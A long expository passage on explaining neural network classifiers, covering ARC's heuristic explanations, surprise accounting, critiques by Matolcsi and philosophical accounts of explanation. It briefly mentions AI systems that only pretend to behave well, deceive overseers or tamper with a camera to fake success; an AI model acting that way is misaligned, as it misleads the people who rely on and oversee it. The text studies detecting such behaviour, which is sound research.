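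When people had explanations but never learned the correct answers, the person and model together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people also learned the correct answer after each case, the two together did better by 0.30, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Only ten of the 74 studies gave such feedback, and none compared otherwise identical groups with and without it. Feedback could still plausibly help, because a clerk who opens each photograph after reading the explanation can gradually learn which explanations go with mistakes. HIVE's participants learned their score only after finishing.

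### Whether usefulness is enough

One could argue that usefulness is the only test that matters, because people want explanations in order to do something, and a faithful explanation that helps nobody has no practical value. Colin and colleagues come close to this view, since they count a model as understood when a person can use the inferred rules to predict its output. Their test also doesn't require deciding what the network actually used, which the automatic metrics have not established.

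A false rationale can help people on one task and mislead them on the next. Suppose an agency tests the bedroom rule on network B with 100 photographs of sparsely furnished rooms, in which every bedroom is lamplit and every kitchen has white ceiling lights. Without a rationale, people correctly predict B's label for 70 of the photographs. With the rule "bedroom if there is a bed", they look more carefully, notice the folded sofa beds, and correctly predict 95. The rule's utility is 95/70, or about 1.36, slightly higher than Grad-CAM's best result with real participants.

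The agency then starts taking its photographs in daylight. B labels every room a kitchen, but the people who learned the rule keep predicting "bedroom" wherever there is a bed. A person who had learned that B relied on lamplight would have predicted the change. The first test could not have revealed this problem, because beds and lamplight always appeared together in it.

Colin and colleagues recognise this danger, and warn that a simple explanation may mislead people if it isn't faithful. Their husky task reduced the danger by including many images in which the animal and the background suggested different labels. That only works for other possible reasons the researchers have thought of. For example, the agency won't include a photo of a bedroom in daylight unless someone there suspects that lighting affects the predictions.

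## Explanations as revisable estimates, scored in bits

A test with people can miss network B's dependence on lamplight. A proof has to cover every possible photograph, so it can't miss the dependence, but verification software can find proofs only for small networks and small changes to the image. ARC proposes a mathematical approach that doesn't require certainty, in which researchers would calculate a best guess about a network's behaviour from its weights and correct the guess whenever somebody finds something it left out.

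ARC calls such an estimate a heuristic explanation. The result is a number, such as the share of daylit bedrooms that the network labels "kitchen". According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the reasoning behind the number could be as large as the network and just as hard to read. For AlexNet, that could mean tens of millions of values. A clerk could then use the estimates but not read the reasoning behind them.

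### What a proof has to rule out

ARC objects that a proof about a large network has to allow for every way its parts might interact, even when the interactions are incidental to the behaviour. Suppose network A's final sum also includes 100 minor feature maps, each of which adds or subtracts 0.01. Without them, the sum for a photograph with a bed and a pillow is 1. If all 100 maps subtract, the sum falls to 0 and the label becomes "kitchen". A proof that the label is always "bedroom" must rule this out, and there may be no simple reason why it can't happen.

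An estimate is much easier. If each map is equally likely to add or subtract, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 subtract at once is 1 in 2^100. This estimate relies on the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unconnected until someone points out a connection. People reason the same way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives 1/10 as the best guess.

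The guess can also be badly wrong. If someone discovers that all 100 maps respond to lamplight, and so rise and fall together, the sum is either 2 or 0, and the estimated chance of the label "kitchen" rises from almost nothing to one half. A valid proof never needs such a correction. ARC hopes to reach robust conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure, but this gives weaker assurance than a proof because a search can miss something.

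### The missing anti-curve detector

ARC takes its convolutional example from InceptionV1, where a five-by-five grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a late one. Olah and colleagues read this grid as evidence that the early detector activates the late one. The grid alone can't prove this, because the late detector also takes input from other filters. One of them might be an "anti-curve detector" that responds whenever the early curve detector does and cancels its effect. ARC points out that circuit researchers reasonably assume no such filter exists if nobody has found one. In ARC's terms, they are already giving an informal heuristic explanation.

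A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the revision would work. Let *a* be the response of the early curve detector and *b* the response of another filter, and suppose the late detector adds them up as

y = 2a − b

Both responses have a variance of 1. The variance of the sum is

Var(y) = 4 Var(a) + Var(b) − 4 Cov(a, b)

If nobody has pointed out a connection between *a* and *b*, their covariance counts as 0 and the estimate is 4 + 1 = 5. If somebody then examines the earlier layers and finds that the covariance is 0.9, the estimate becomes 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. The second filter is nearly an anti-curve detector. The average rise in *y* that goes with a rise of 1 in *a* also falls from 2 to 1.1.

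The change carries over to the next step of the network, which replaces negative totals with 0. If *y* follows a bell curve centred on 0, its average after this step is its standard deviation divided by √(2π). The estimate of that average falls from 0.89 to 0.47, and the estimated share of positions where *y* exceeds 3 falls from about 9% to about 0.6%. Leaving out one covariance therefore roughly doubled the estimated average but multiplied the estimated rate of strong responses by 16. ARC most wants estimates of rare events, and in this example the omission distorted that estimate the most.

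### Surprise accounting

To compare explanations, ARC measures surprise in bits. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a correct guess about a coin toss is worth 1 bit and an event that was certain is worth 0. The score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the unexplained coincidences in the explanation. The second measures how surprising the behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation. A lower total is better.

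ARC illustrates the score with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, which gives 2^8 = 256 possible combinations. Its top and bottom halves take the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, yet the output is TRUE for every combination anyone tries.

| Explanation so far | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
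|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well have been FALSE, so each adds 1 bit to the score. Noticing that the last gate is an OR instead of an AND adds 1 bit, because there were two possibilities. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three-quarters of random inputs, so each output now adds only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

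The next pattern is in the NOT gates. In the first layer, an input has a NOT gate in one half of the circuit exactly when the matching input in the other half doesn't. In every later layer, either both matching inputs have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs of matching inputs, so describing the pattern takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the two signals reaching the last gate tend to be opposites, with a correlation of −0.125. The chance that both are FALSE falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × (1 − 0.125), or about 0.219, and the chance that the gate outputs TRUE rises to about 0.781. This saves barely enough bits to offset the 15 used to describe the pattern.

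Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Noting this for all seven pairs takes 7 bits. We now know that the bottom half is exactly the negation of the top half, just as "not *p* or not *q*" is the negation of "*p* and *q*". A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains. This last explanation is a proof, but the earlier ones lowered the score without being proofs.

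ARC can be confident that 23 bits is about the best possible total because it built the circuit. It chose the top half at random, copied and negated it, and joined the halves with an OR. Filling in the bottom half and the last gate by tossing coins would have about a 1 in 8.4 million chance of producing this pattern, which is 23 bits. In general, ARC suggests comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

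In the table, the pattern of NOT gates improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the final explanation depends on it. An automated search that kept only clear improvements might have discarded the pattern and never found the rest of the explanation.

### Lookup tables and description length

ARC scores an explanation by adding the bits needed to describe it to the bits of surprise it leaves. A table of inputs and outputs is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total. This could apply to a network that has memorised its labels, as networks did when Adebayo and colleagues trained them on shuffled labels. For 100 photographs with random labels evenly divided between two classes, a table of the labels takes 100 bits and leaves no surprise. Suppose instead that a network learned to recognise beds, and that describing the mechanism takes 30 bits and leaves 20 bits of surprise.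 The total is 50, so the table is no longer good enough.

This resembles the two-part description length that Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken use to choose between sets of rules. ARC itself compares its approach to the Bayesian information criterion, a formula that adds a penalty for each free parameter to a measure of how badly a model fits the data.

Description length, applied to filter activity and labels, could not distinguish a rule about filter 12 from a rule about filter 31 when the two filters were active on the same images. ARC's score can in principle penalise a rule that merely coincides with the network's behaviour, because a heuristic explanation has to derive its estimate from the weights. If the later layers give no weight to filter 31, describing what that filter detects adds bits to the explanation without changing its estimate of the label. However, somebody has to decide how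 many bits each observation about a real network counts for, and this is harder for continuous weights than for gates with two possible settings.

### Proofs and estimates for one small transformer

The first comparison of proofs with heuristic explanations involved a small transformer trained to find the largest of several numbers, a task called max-of-k. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, whose work ARC supported, wrote several proofs of lower bounds on the transformer's accuracy. At one extreme, a brute-force proof checks every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof very long. At the other, a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% is very short but uninformative. The proofs between these extremes used what the researchers had learned about the transformer's internal structure. Better use of that structure gave a tighter bound for the same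 length of proof.

ARC takes this as clear evidence that shorter proofs explain more. But the best available bound loosened as the proofs got shorter, and ARC expects this loosening to get much worse in large networks. Gabriel Wu, a visitor to ARC, then drafted a heuristic explanation of the same transformer. He roughly followed one of the proofs but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and his estimates came much closer to the true accuracy.

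The result is encouraging but limited. A guaranteed lower bound can't exceed the true value, so an estimate that may err in either direction can more easily come close to it. The transformer was also tiny, and it found the largest number in a list rather than classifying images.

### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more practical standard. Anyone can estimate how often a network outputs "bedroom" by running it on random photographs and counting. A useful understanding of the weights should allow an estimate at least as accurate with the same amount of computation. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

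Take a network with weights θ. An estimator receives the weights, an explanation no longer than roughly the weights themselves, and a tolerance ε. It may use about as much computation as 1/ε² runs of the network. Its squared error must satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

The right-hand side is the error to expect from 1/ε² random samples. If ε is 0.01 and the network labels half of all photographs "bedroom", the estimator may use as much computation as 10,000 runs of the network, and its error should be at most about half a percentage point.

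This first version has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into two parts, a context *c* and the rest, *x*. The estimator has to predict the average over *x* for a randomly chosen *c*, and its error, averaged over contexts, only has to match that of sampling. In the bedroom case, *c* might specify a house and *x* a photograph taken in it. The explanation is too short to list the answer for every house, so it has to describe how the network works.

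The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it derives its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that unseen inputs resemble the seen ones. Suppose a simple argument from the weights gives an average output of 0, and the estimator then checks 100 of the 2^*n* possible inputs and each gives 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate is 100/2^*n*, because nothing in the argument connects those inputs to the others. The purpose of this restriction is to force the estimator to find the reason for the pattern. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical conjecture.

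The main attraction of heuristic explanations is that they can help estimate the probability of rare events. In one of ARC's examples, an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the structure of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is 10^−18. Estimating this directly by sampling would take around 10^18 runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

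### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's strongest published results concern multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random, untrained weights. In an MLP, every unit takes input from all the units in the previous layer, as in the final layers of AlexNet. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes how to estimate the average output of such a network without running it on any input.

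The method, cumulant propagation, extends the calculation for *y* = 2*a* − *b*. It starts from inputs that follow a bell curve, so their averages, variances and covariances are known. It then calculates the same quantities for each layer from those of the layer before, until it reaches the output. With more computation, it also tracks more complicated dependencies, such as those among three or four units at once. All these quantities are called cumulants. In a wide network with random weights, the simplest cumulants contain most of the information, so dropping the rest does little harm.

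For a network with *n* units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach an error of order ε. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives a time proportional to *n*/ε² for its best algorithm. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, ARC's algorithms were more accurate than sampling at amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

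The advantage was larger for rare events. Using about as much arithmetic as *N* samples require, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30%. If *N* is a million, such an event has a probability of one in 100 million, and sampling would have a 99% chance of never producing it.

These are real gains over a strong baseline, but they are measured in arithmetic operations. On actual hardware, the method was often slower than sampling, because ARC had made no serious attempt to optimise it. Accuracy also gets worse with depth, and AIcrowd, a platform that runs machine-learning contests, notes that the methods break down as layers are added. Finally, a network with random weights has no learned behaviour to explain.

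### Trained networks

Training removes the property that makes the random case manageable. It can make particular complicated dependencies very important, and an algorithm that drops them will miss what the network has learned. ARC suspects that some form of advice, updated after every training step, could specify which dependencies the algorithm should track. It compares the random case to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step to be much harder. In 2025 it reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the second set of weights.

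ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, shows how hard even very small trained networks are to explain. It includes recurrent networks that read a sequence one number at a time and are trained to find the position of the second-largest number. The smallest has ten parameters, reads two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 attempts. ARC's researchers derived almost exactly this error rate from the weights.

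They also scored the explanation in bits. Checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them added 14 bits, and four comparisons between coefficients added another 4. Two pairs of coefficients also had to be equal to within about one part in 2^11, which added 11 bits per pair and brought the total to about 40. Steps that would have worked for any weights, such as rescaling the network into a standard form, added nothing. ARC defines full understanding as a total no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network, and thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

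The researchers roughly matched sampling for a network with 32 parameters and 98.5% accuracy, and they think they more or less fully understand it. They have done neither for a network with 432 parameters and 95.3% accuracy, though they worked out what several of its 16 hidden units do and used the idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand. Olah's team treated its hand-built curve detectors as strong support for the curve circuit. By ARC's standard, building a working substitute isn't enough, because nobody has derived the trained network's own accuracy from its weights.

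None of these results covers a trained convolutional classifier. In 2025 ARC listed even CNNs with random weights as an unsolved problem, and its curve-detector example is a verbal argument with no calculated estimate. AlexNet has about 140,000 times as many parameters as the recurrent network that ARC couldn't explain. So far, the proposal provides a standard for judging explanations of image classifiers but no method for producing them.

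### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and then published three posts criticizing its plans. ARC recommends the posts to anyone who wants to understand the objections. He worries most about what he and ARC call empirical regularities. For example, if a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama", the reason is in American history and can't be found by studying the weights. Within the model, the connection is just a brute fact of the training data.

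Image classifiers depend on many such facts. BagNet treats fingers as evidence for a tench because anglers like to hold the fish up for the camera. A researcher can work out how the network turns fingers into a higher tench score but can't learn from the weights why anglers pose that way, so an explanation has to take some facts as given.

But almost anything could then count as given. Suppose a CNN diagnoses COVID-19 correctly on every X-ray in a test. Someone could call this a regularity of the data and never discover that the network reads the printed characters in the corner. Matolcsi's example is a language model that behaves well whenever it is prompted to. If that counts as a brute fact, we can't tell from the explanation whether the model is only pretending. He saw no principled way to distinguish such cases from "Barack Obama".

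ARC planned at the time to avoid drawing a line by giving an automatic search a limited budget and a score that rewarded it for explaining the important things first. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could design such a score. Suppose a model has learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. An explanation that derives both facts from gravity seems better than one that lists them, but a search rewarded for finding such explanations could use up its whole budget rediscovering physics that the model never learned.

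He also questioned the belief that every striking regularity has a reasonably short explanation, which ARC calls the no-coincidence principle. The Hadamard conjecture states that certain square tables of +1s and −1s exist in every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but Matolcsi reports that he and his colleagues looked for a simple argument for it and found none. This casts some doubt on a plan that needs explanations to exist in every case, though it doesn't refute the principle, since someone may still find an explanation.

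Explanations that mention goals pose another problem, because they can leave out how the goal is achieved. People expect food in a shop because stocking the shelves is somebody's job, even if they don't know how the food gets there. But if a security system is explained only as competently keeping a diamond visible on camera, the explanation fits a system that guards the diamond and one that tampers with the camera equally well.

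### What ARC conceded and what it changed

One ARC researcher first replied that a formal framework for heuristic arguments would be valuable even without an answer about empirical regularities. After more discussion, he conceded that Matolcsi was basically right, because any realistic application involves a model trained on real data. He still thought the problem would be easier to study once researchers had a working notion of explanation, but he agreed to give both some attention at the same time.

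By 2026 ARC had also changed its view of what can be a brute fact. In 2024 it had listed the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess as a possible empirical regularity, although that value follows entirely from the rules. This was a dangerous concession, because a model's honesty could then be a brute fact too. ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation, and that brute facts can come only from outside data. It should therefore be possible to calculate how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, more efficiently than by playing out many games.

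ARC allows ordinary sampling for the outside data because training has optimised the network to look good to people, and perhaps to deceive them, whereas nothing has optimised the world in that way. In the bedroom example, researchers could count how many bedrooms are lamplit, but they would have to derive from the weights that network B labels a room "bedroom" when lamplight exceeds 0.5. If 60% of the bedrooms in a new collection are lamplit, the count and the derived rule together predict that B will recognise 60% of them, while the human-readable bedroom rule would have predicted nearly all.

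ARC prefers that explanations take only simple facts as given. "Obama follows Barack" takes very little to state. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model it describes, so taking it as given would gain nothing. ARC also believes it no longer needs a score that ranks behaviours by importance. It now wants a single explanation, about as large as the network, that covers all the structure the network has learned. The explanation would leave out unstructured details, which the estimator would work out as its budget allowed.

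These replies seem to meet the objection for network B, where one number describes the lighting, but they are less convincing for ordinary photographs. To estimate a CNN's average behaviour on bedrooms, researchers need a mathematical description of what bedroom photographs look like. The obvious candidate is an image generator, but that is itself a neural network trained on real data, so part of the problem applies to the generator too, as ARC's researchers acknowledged when discussing a similar proposal. ARC also admits that it has spent very little time on these questions.

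### The plan in late 2026

ARC currently plans to monitor training, detect structure as it enters the weights, and turn that structure into advice for an estimator. The estimator would then calculate the probability of some dangerous behaviour, and further training would reduce that probability. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the reason for finding explanations during training. If an explanation is no larger than the model, a search that improves both step by step might find the explanation with about as much computation as it takes to find the model. The post presents this idea as a plausible conjecture and concedes that explanations can sometimes be larger than the rules they explain.

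ARC now has a second reason. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a network's weights could hide their workings this way, studying the finished network might be hopeless in the worst case, whereas a record of the training would show each piece of structure as it appeared. Relying on such a record would rule out the usual case, where someone has only a finished classifier and wants to know why it labels a room "kitchen". Matolcsi raised the related worry that a company might build on an old model whose training nobody had monitored.

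The step from structure to advice is the least developed. Mike, the ARC researcher whose personal account sets out this plan, writes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag". Work on detecting when a network gets a good result for the wrong reason is mostly on hold. ARC and AIcrowd are running a contest to improve the estimates for random MLPs, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds.

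Insiders disagree about the odds that the full plan will work. Matolcsi puts them at about zero, and reports that his former colleagues usually said 10 to 20%. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), who came back to lead the organisation, gives its most ambitious goals about a 10% chance. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. In the comments, he writes that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

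## What makes something an explanation of a network

ARC would accept a calculation as an explanation even if nobody could read it, whereas Colin and colleagues counted a model as understood once people could predict its output. Since at least the 1940s, philosophers of science have disagreed about what an explanation has to provide, and their main answers now appear in work on neural networks.

### Parts and what they do

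On the mechanistic view, explaining something means showing how a system's parts produce it. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* takes this view from biology and neuroscience and applies it to deep learning. Researchers divide the system into parts, work out what each part does, and, if they can, rebuild the behaviour from the parts. In a CNN, the parts are filters, layers and circuits, and their activities include convolution and pooling. Rabiza's main example from vision is the curve circuit, where setting the weights by hand counts as rebuilding the behaviour.

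Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a stricter version. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A network that does well on new images has learned some internal structure, because its success would otherwise be a miracle.
2. That structure produces the output, so the reason for a label is inside the network.
3. Two systems can produce the same outputs by different steps.
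4. An explanation therefore has to match the network's steps as well as its labels.

They call the ideal account of those steps the ur-explanation. An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the values it predicts at each layer match the network's. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the outputs match, so on the lamplit photographs the bedroom rule is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to network B.

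Rabiza expects traditional mechanists to object that a complete mechanism has physical parts, whereas a network is an abstract calculation that can run on many kinds of hardware. He replies that an account can deliberately leave out the hardware and still be a sketch of a mechanism. This reply seems good enough for the bedroom network, which should give the same label on any computer that runs it correctly.

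Establishing what a part does is harder than establishing that it matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a part's causal relevance from its causal role. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so the immediate loss doesn't show what the silenced region does. Similarly, if setting filter 12 to zero removes the label "bedroom", the filter might detect beds, or it might keep other responses within a range that the later layers can use.

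Hu and colleagues recommend first stating a filter's proposed role, then predicting which later values in the network should change when the filter is altered and which should not. If filter 12 only detects beds, setting it to zero should not change the later values for a photograph without a bed.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions whether a network has one true division into parts. It argues that no level of description is uniquely mechanistic, and that the most important level usually depends on the researchers' goal. Someone repairing a curve detector needs a description of individual weights, while someone comparing two whole networks may only need a description of their layers.

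### What would have changed the label

The interventionist account comes from the philosopher James Woodward. As Rabiza explains it, *x* causes *y* if changing *x*, without changing anything else that could affect *y*, changes *y*. Stefan Buijsman applied this account to AI in 2022. The argument assumes that someone who asks why a label is "bedroom" wants to know what the label depended on. The result of a change can establish that dependence, which a correlation can't do. An explanation must therefore support claims about what would have happened under different conditions, ideally a wide range of them.

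One such claim about network B is that its label would have been "kitchen" under white light. The claim that B's label is "kitchen" whenever lamplight is below 0.5 is better because it covers many photographs. The claim that removing the bed would change B's label is false. An auditor can check all three without reading any weights, which makes this account attractive for commercial models.

The simple version has trouble with photographs that contain two beds, either of which is enough for the label. Removing one bed doesn't change the label, so neither bed seems to be a cause. Chockler and Halpern's theory handles this by also considering what happens when the other bed is hidden. It is also hard in practice to change only one thing in a photograph. For example, switching off a lamp also changes the colour of the pillow.

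Even a complete set of correct predictions about the effects of changes can leave out how the network works. Someone could know exactly which images activate a curve detector without knowing how line detectors in the previous layer combine to activate it. Anyone who wants to edit the weights needs to know this, though the clerk at the property website does not. Rabiza argues that the two accounts complement each other, since knowing the mechanism helps researchers predict the effects of changes.

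### Explanations for a particular person

On pragmatic accounts, an explanation answers somebody's question, and people differ in what they ask and what they already know. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, associate this view with the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein. Since nobody can hold 61 million parameters in mind, an explanation may leave out or distort whatever doesn't matter to the question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree in part, holding that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and what the person wants to do.

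Scientists often use simplifications they know are false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, yet it helps people understand why the pressure in a tyre rises on a hot day. The philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that a simplified model of an AI system can provide real understanding in the same way, even though it works differently from the system.

People can feel they understand something when they don't. Someone who reads the bedroom rule for network B will probably be satisfied with it. A pragmatist can reply that mistaken understanding doesn't count, but then needs a test other than the reader's satisfaction to identify it.

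The comparison with gases suggests that a simplified explanation is reasonable if we know what it leaves out and where it fails. Physicists know both for the gas law, which fails at very high pressure, for example. The bedroom rule is a similar simplification of network A. It leaves out the weights and fails in predictable cases, such as when a bed and a pillow are in shadow. The rule doesn't simplify network B, because it names objects that have no effect on that network's label.

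### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. Her argument can be put in four steps:

1. If a separate, readable account matched the black box on every input, it could replace the black box.
2. If it doesn't match on every input, it is wrong about the black box in some cases.
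3. The person who relies on the account usually can't tell which cases those are.
4. For decisions such as bail or a medical diagnosis, people should therefore use a model that is readable in itself.

The conclusion also requires readable models to be accurate enough, and Rudin argues that they often are.

Fleisher's comparison with scientific models is a good reply to the view that simplification alone disqualifies an explanation, since that view would rule out most of physics. But the comparison doesn't answer the third step. A physicist can say when the gas law will fail, whereas a fidelity of 88% doesn't show which cases make up the other 12%. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest when an unnoticed error would do serious harm.

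Rudin's argument for choosing readable models is weaker for photographs. When Padalkar and colleagues replaced a network's last layers with rules, the result was clearly less accurate than the original network. ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped design, gave explanations that ranked the parts of invented birds in roughly the opposite order to their real effects. As Jacovi and Goldberg warned, a model meant to be readable can still mislead. Rudin's advice also doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use, because it is about which model to choose.

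### Explaining a label and justifying it

Explaining a label means identifying what made the network produce it, while justifying it means giving reasons to believe it is correct. For network A and an ordinary bedroom, the bedroom rule does both, because the label depended on the bed and the pillow, which are good evidence of a bedroom.

In other photographs, explaining the label is different from justifying it. When network A labels a kitchen with a sofa bed "bedroom", the rule correctly explains the label, but the label is wrong. When network B labels a lamplit bedroom "bedroom", the rule justifies the label without explaining it. "The light is warm" explains B's label but is poor evidence that the room is a bedroom.

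People can also trust a label because the network has usually been right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to believing an oracle. In their example, an AI recommends a stock, and the investor wants reasons based on the business, not only on the AI's record. They add that a record is especially weak evidence if the AI might have a motive to mislead the investor. Even without deception, a record may not hold in new conditions, as network B's perfect record on lamplit photographs doesn't carry over to daylight.

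Someone who has been refused a loan may need both kinds of reason. The applicant has to know whether income and savings justify the refusal in order to appeal it, while an investigator checking whether the lender's model discriminates has to know whether the model used race.

### A true reason that nobody understands

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien concepts" to mean concepts that matter to a network's calculation but that people can't grasp even with help. The scattered pixels in the work on overinterpretation might be traces of such a concept, although they could be quirks of nearly blank images.

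Suppose a label depends on a pattern of 51 scattered pixels. A mechanist would accept an accurate account of how the network processes the pattern as an explanation, and an interventionist would accept a correct account of which changes to the pattern alter the label. A pragmatist would accept an account only once it had helped somebody. It might help the clerk even if the clerk sees no meaning in the pattern, for example if labels that depend on it are often wrong.

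Whether networks contain many alien concepts is an open question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that, given good explanations and enough time, people could understand most of what is important to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, or all of it in the conjecture's strong form. They call this the principle of explanatory optimism. They give no argument for either form, but they think mechanistic research will fail if the weak form is false. They have also not yet defined which systems the conjecture covers.

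People may be able to learn a concept that means nothing to them today. Medical students learn to recognise patterns in X-rays that they couldn't see before their training. A few strange-looking pixels aren't enough to show that similar training couldn't teach people a network's concepts.

### Lookup tables and complete records

A table of the network's label for every photograph in a collection is completely accurate, but few people would call it an explanation. It doesn't show how the network reached any label, and it can't be used to predict the label of a photograph outside the collection.

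In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) discuss what they call the straightforward explanation, which lists every step of arithmetic the network carries out on one image. By their definition, this is a valid mechanistic explanation because it concerns the network itself, refers to real parts, follows the causes without a gap, and makes claims that anyone can test. They still consider it a bad explanation because it is as complicated as the network, treats every image separately, and predicts nothing new.

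This seems right, but it concedes that giving the parts and their organisation isn't enough for a good explanation, and that some standard of simplicity has to come from elsewhere. Conversely, for a network that has memorised random labels, a table would count as a good enough explanation under ARC's surprise accounting.

### Two accounts that fit equally well

Suppose a property website wants to flag photographs of rooms that have a bed or a sink but not both. A small network has two internal units and flags a photograph if 3 × unit 1 − 4 × unit 2 is above 0.5.

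| Objects in the photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | 3 × unit 1 − 4 × unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Two researchers, Ana and Ben, study the network. Ana decides that unit 1 means "at least one object" when it is above 0.5, and that unit 2 means "both objects" when it is above 1. Ben decides that unit 2 means "at least one object" when it is above 0.25, and that unit 1 means "both objects" when it is above 1.5. Both accounts fit every row of the table. Ana and Ben agree that the network flags rooms with at least one object but not both, but they disagree about what each unit means.

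An intervention can settle which account is right. Suppose we take a photograph with one object and raise unit 1 from 1 to 2 while leaving unit 2 at 0.5. On Ben's account, unit 1 now means "both objects", so the flag should disappear. But the sum rises to 4 and the flag stays, as Ana's account predicts. Ana's account is also right for every other combination of the values in the table.

Méloux and colleagues searched for such ambiguities in networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three units, on the same problem, known as XOR. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 parts, or circuits, that solved the problem perfectly. On average, about 536 readings fitted the values of a circuit's units, as Ana's and Ben's did.

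They then worked in the other direction, starting from two possible algorithms and looking for units that could be carrying them out. This time they used interventions like the one that refuted Ben, but 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the network still passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm.

The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

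These results are a serious problem for anyone who expects current tests to rule out all but one explanation. However, the networks are mostly tiny, and it is easy to fit "true" and "false" to a continuous value if the threshold can be placed anywhere. Also, two working circuits conflict only if each is claimed to be the network's actual mechanism. A network can contain several circuits that each produce the output alone, just as a photograph can contain several sets of pixels that are each sufficient for the prediction.

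We can't always choose between explanations by picking the simplest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes two minimal explanations that a symmetry of the model exchanges, so no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them. For example, if a network has two identical bed filters and either is enough for the label, a circuit with only the first filter is as simple as a circuit with only the second.

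A completeness test does help in this example. It removes the same parts from the circuit and the full network and checks whether they still behave alike. Removing filter 1 breaks a circuit that contains only filter 1, but the full network still predicts the same label because of filter 2. The one-filter circuit is therefore incomplete, and a circuit with both filters is better.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless maintain that the ur-explanation is unique. They argue that it would be a remarkable coincidence if an account predicted the values in every layer, and described representations that held up under interventions, without being roughly true. This argument is persuasive only if few false accounts could pass the same tests, and the counts from small networks cast doubt on that.

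Hu and colleagues suggest looking for what stays the same across conditions. They cite evidence that separately trained sparse autoencoders can find different features in a network, while the broader groups of directions containing those features are reproducible. If so, the groups would be a safer basis for an explanation than any one feature.

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doesn't ask for a unique explanation. "Heuristic" has yet another meaning here, a simple function inside the network, such as one that adds 5 to a "dog" feature when dog ears and a dog snout are present. The post accepts several accounts of one prediction if each is

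- faithful, so that it correctly represents the network's computation,
- complete, so that it includes everything the network used,
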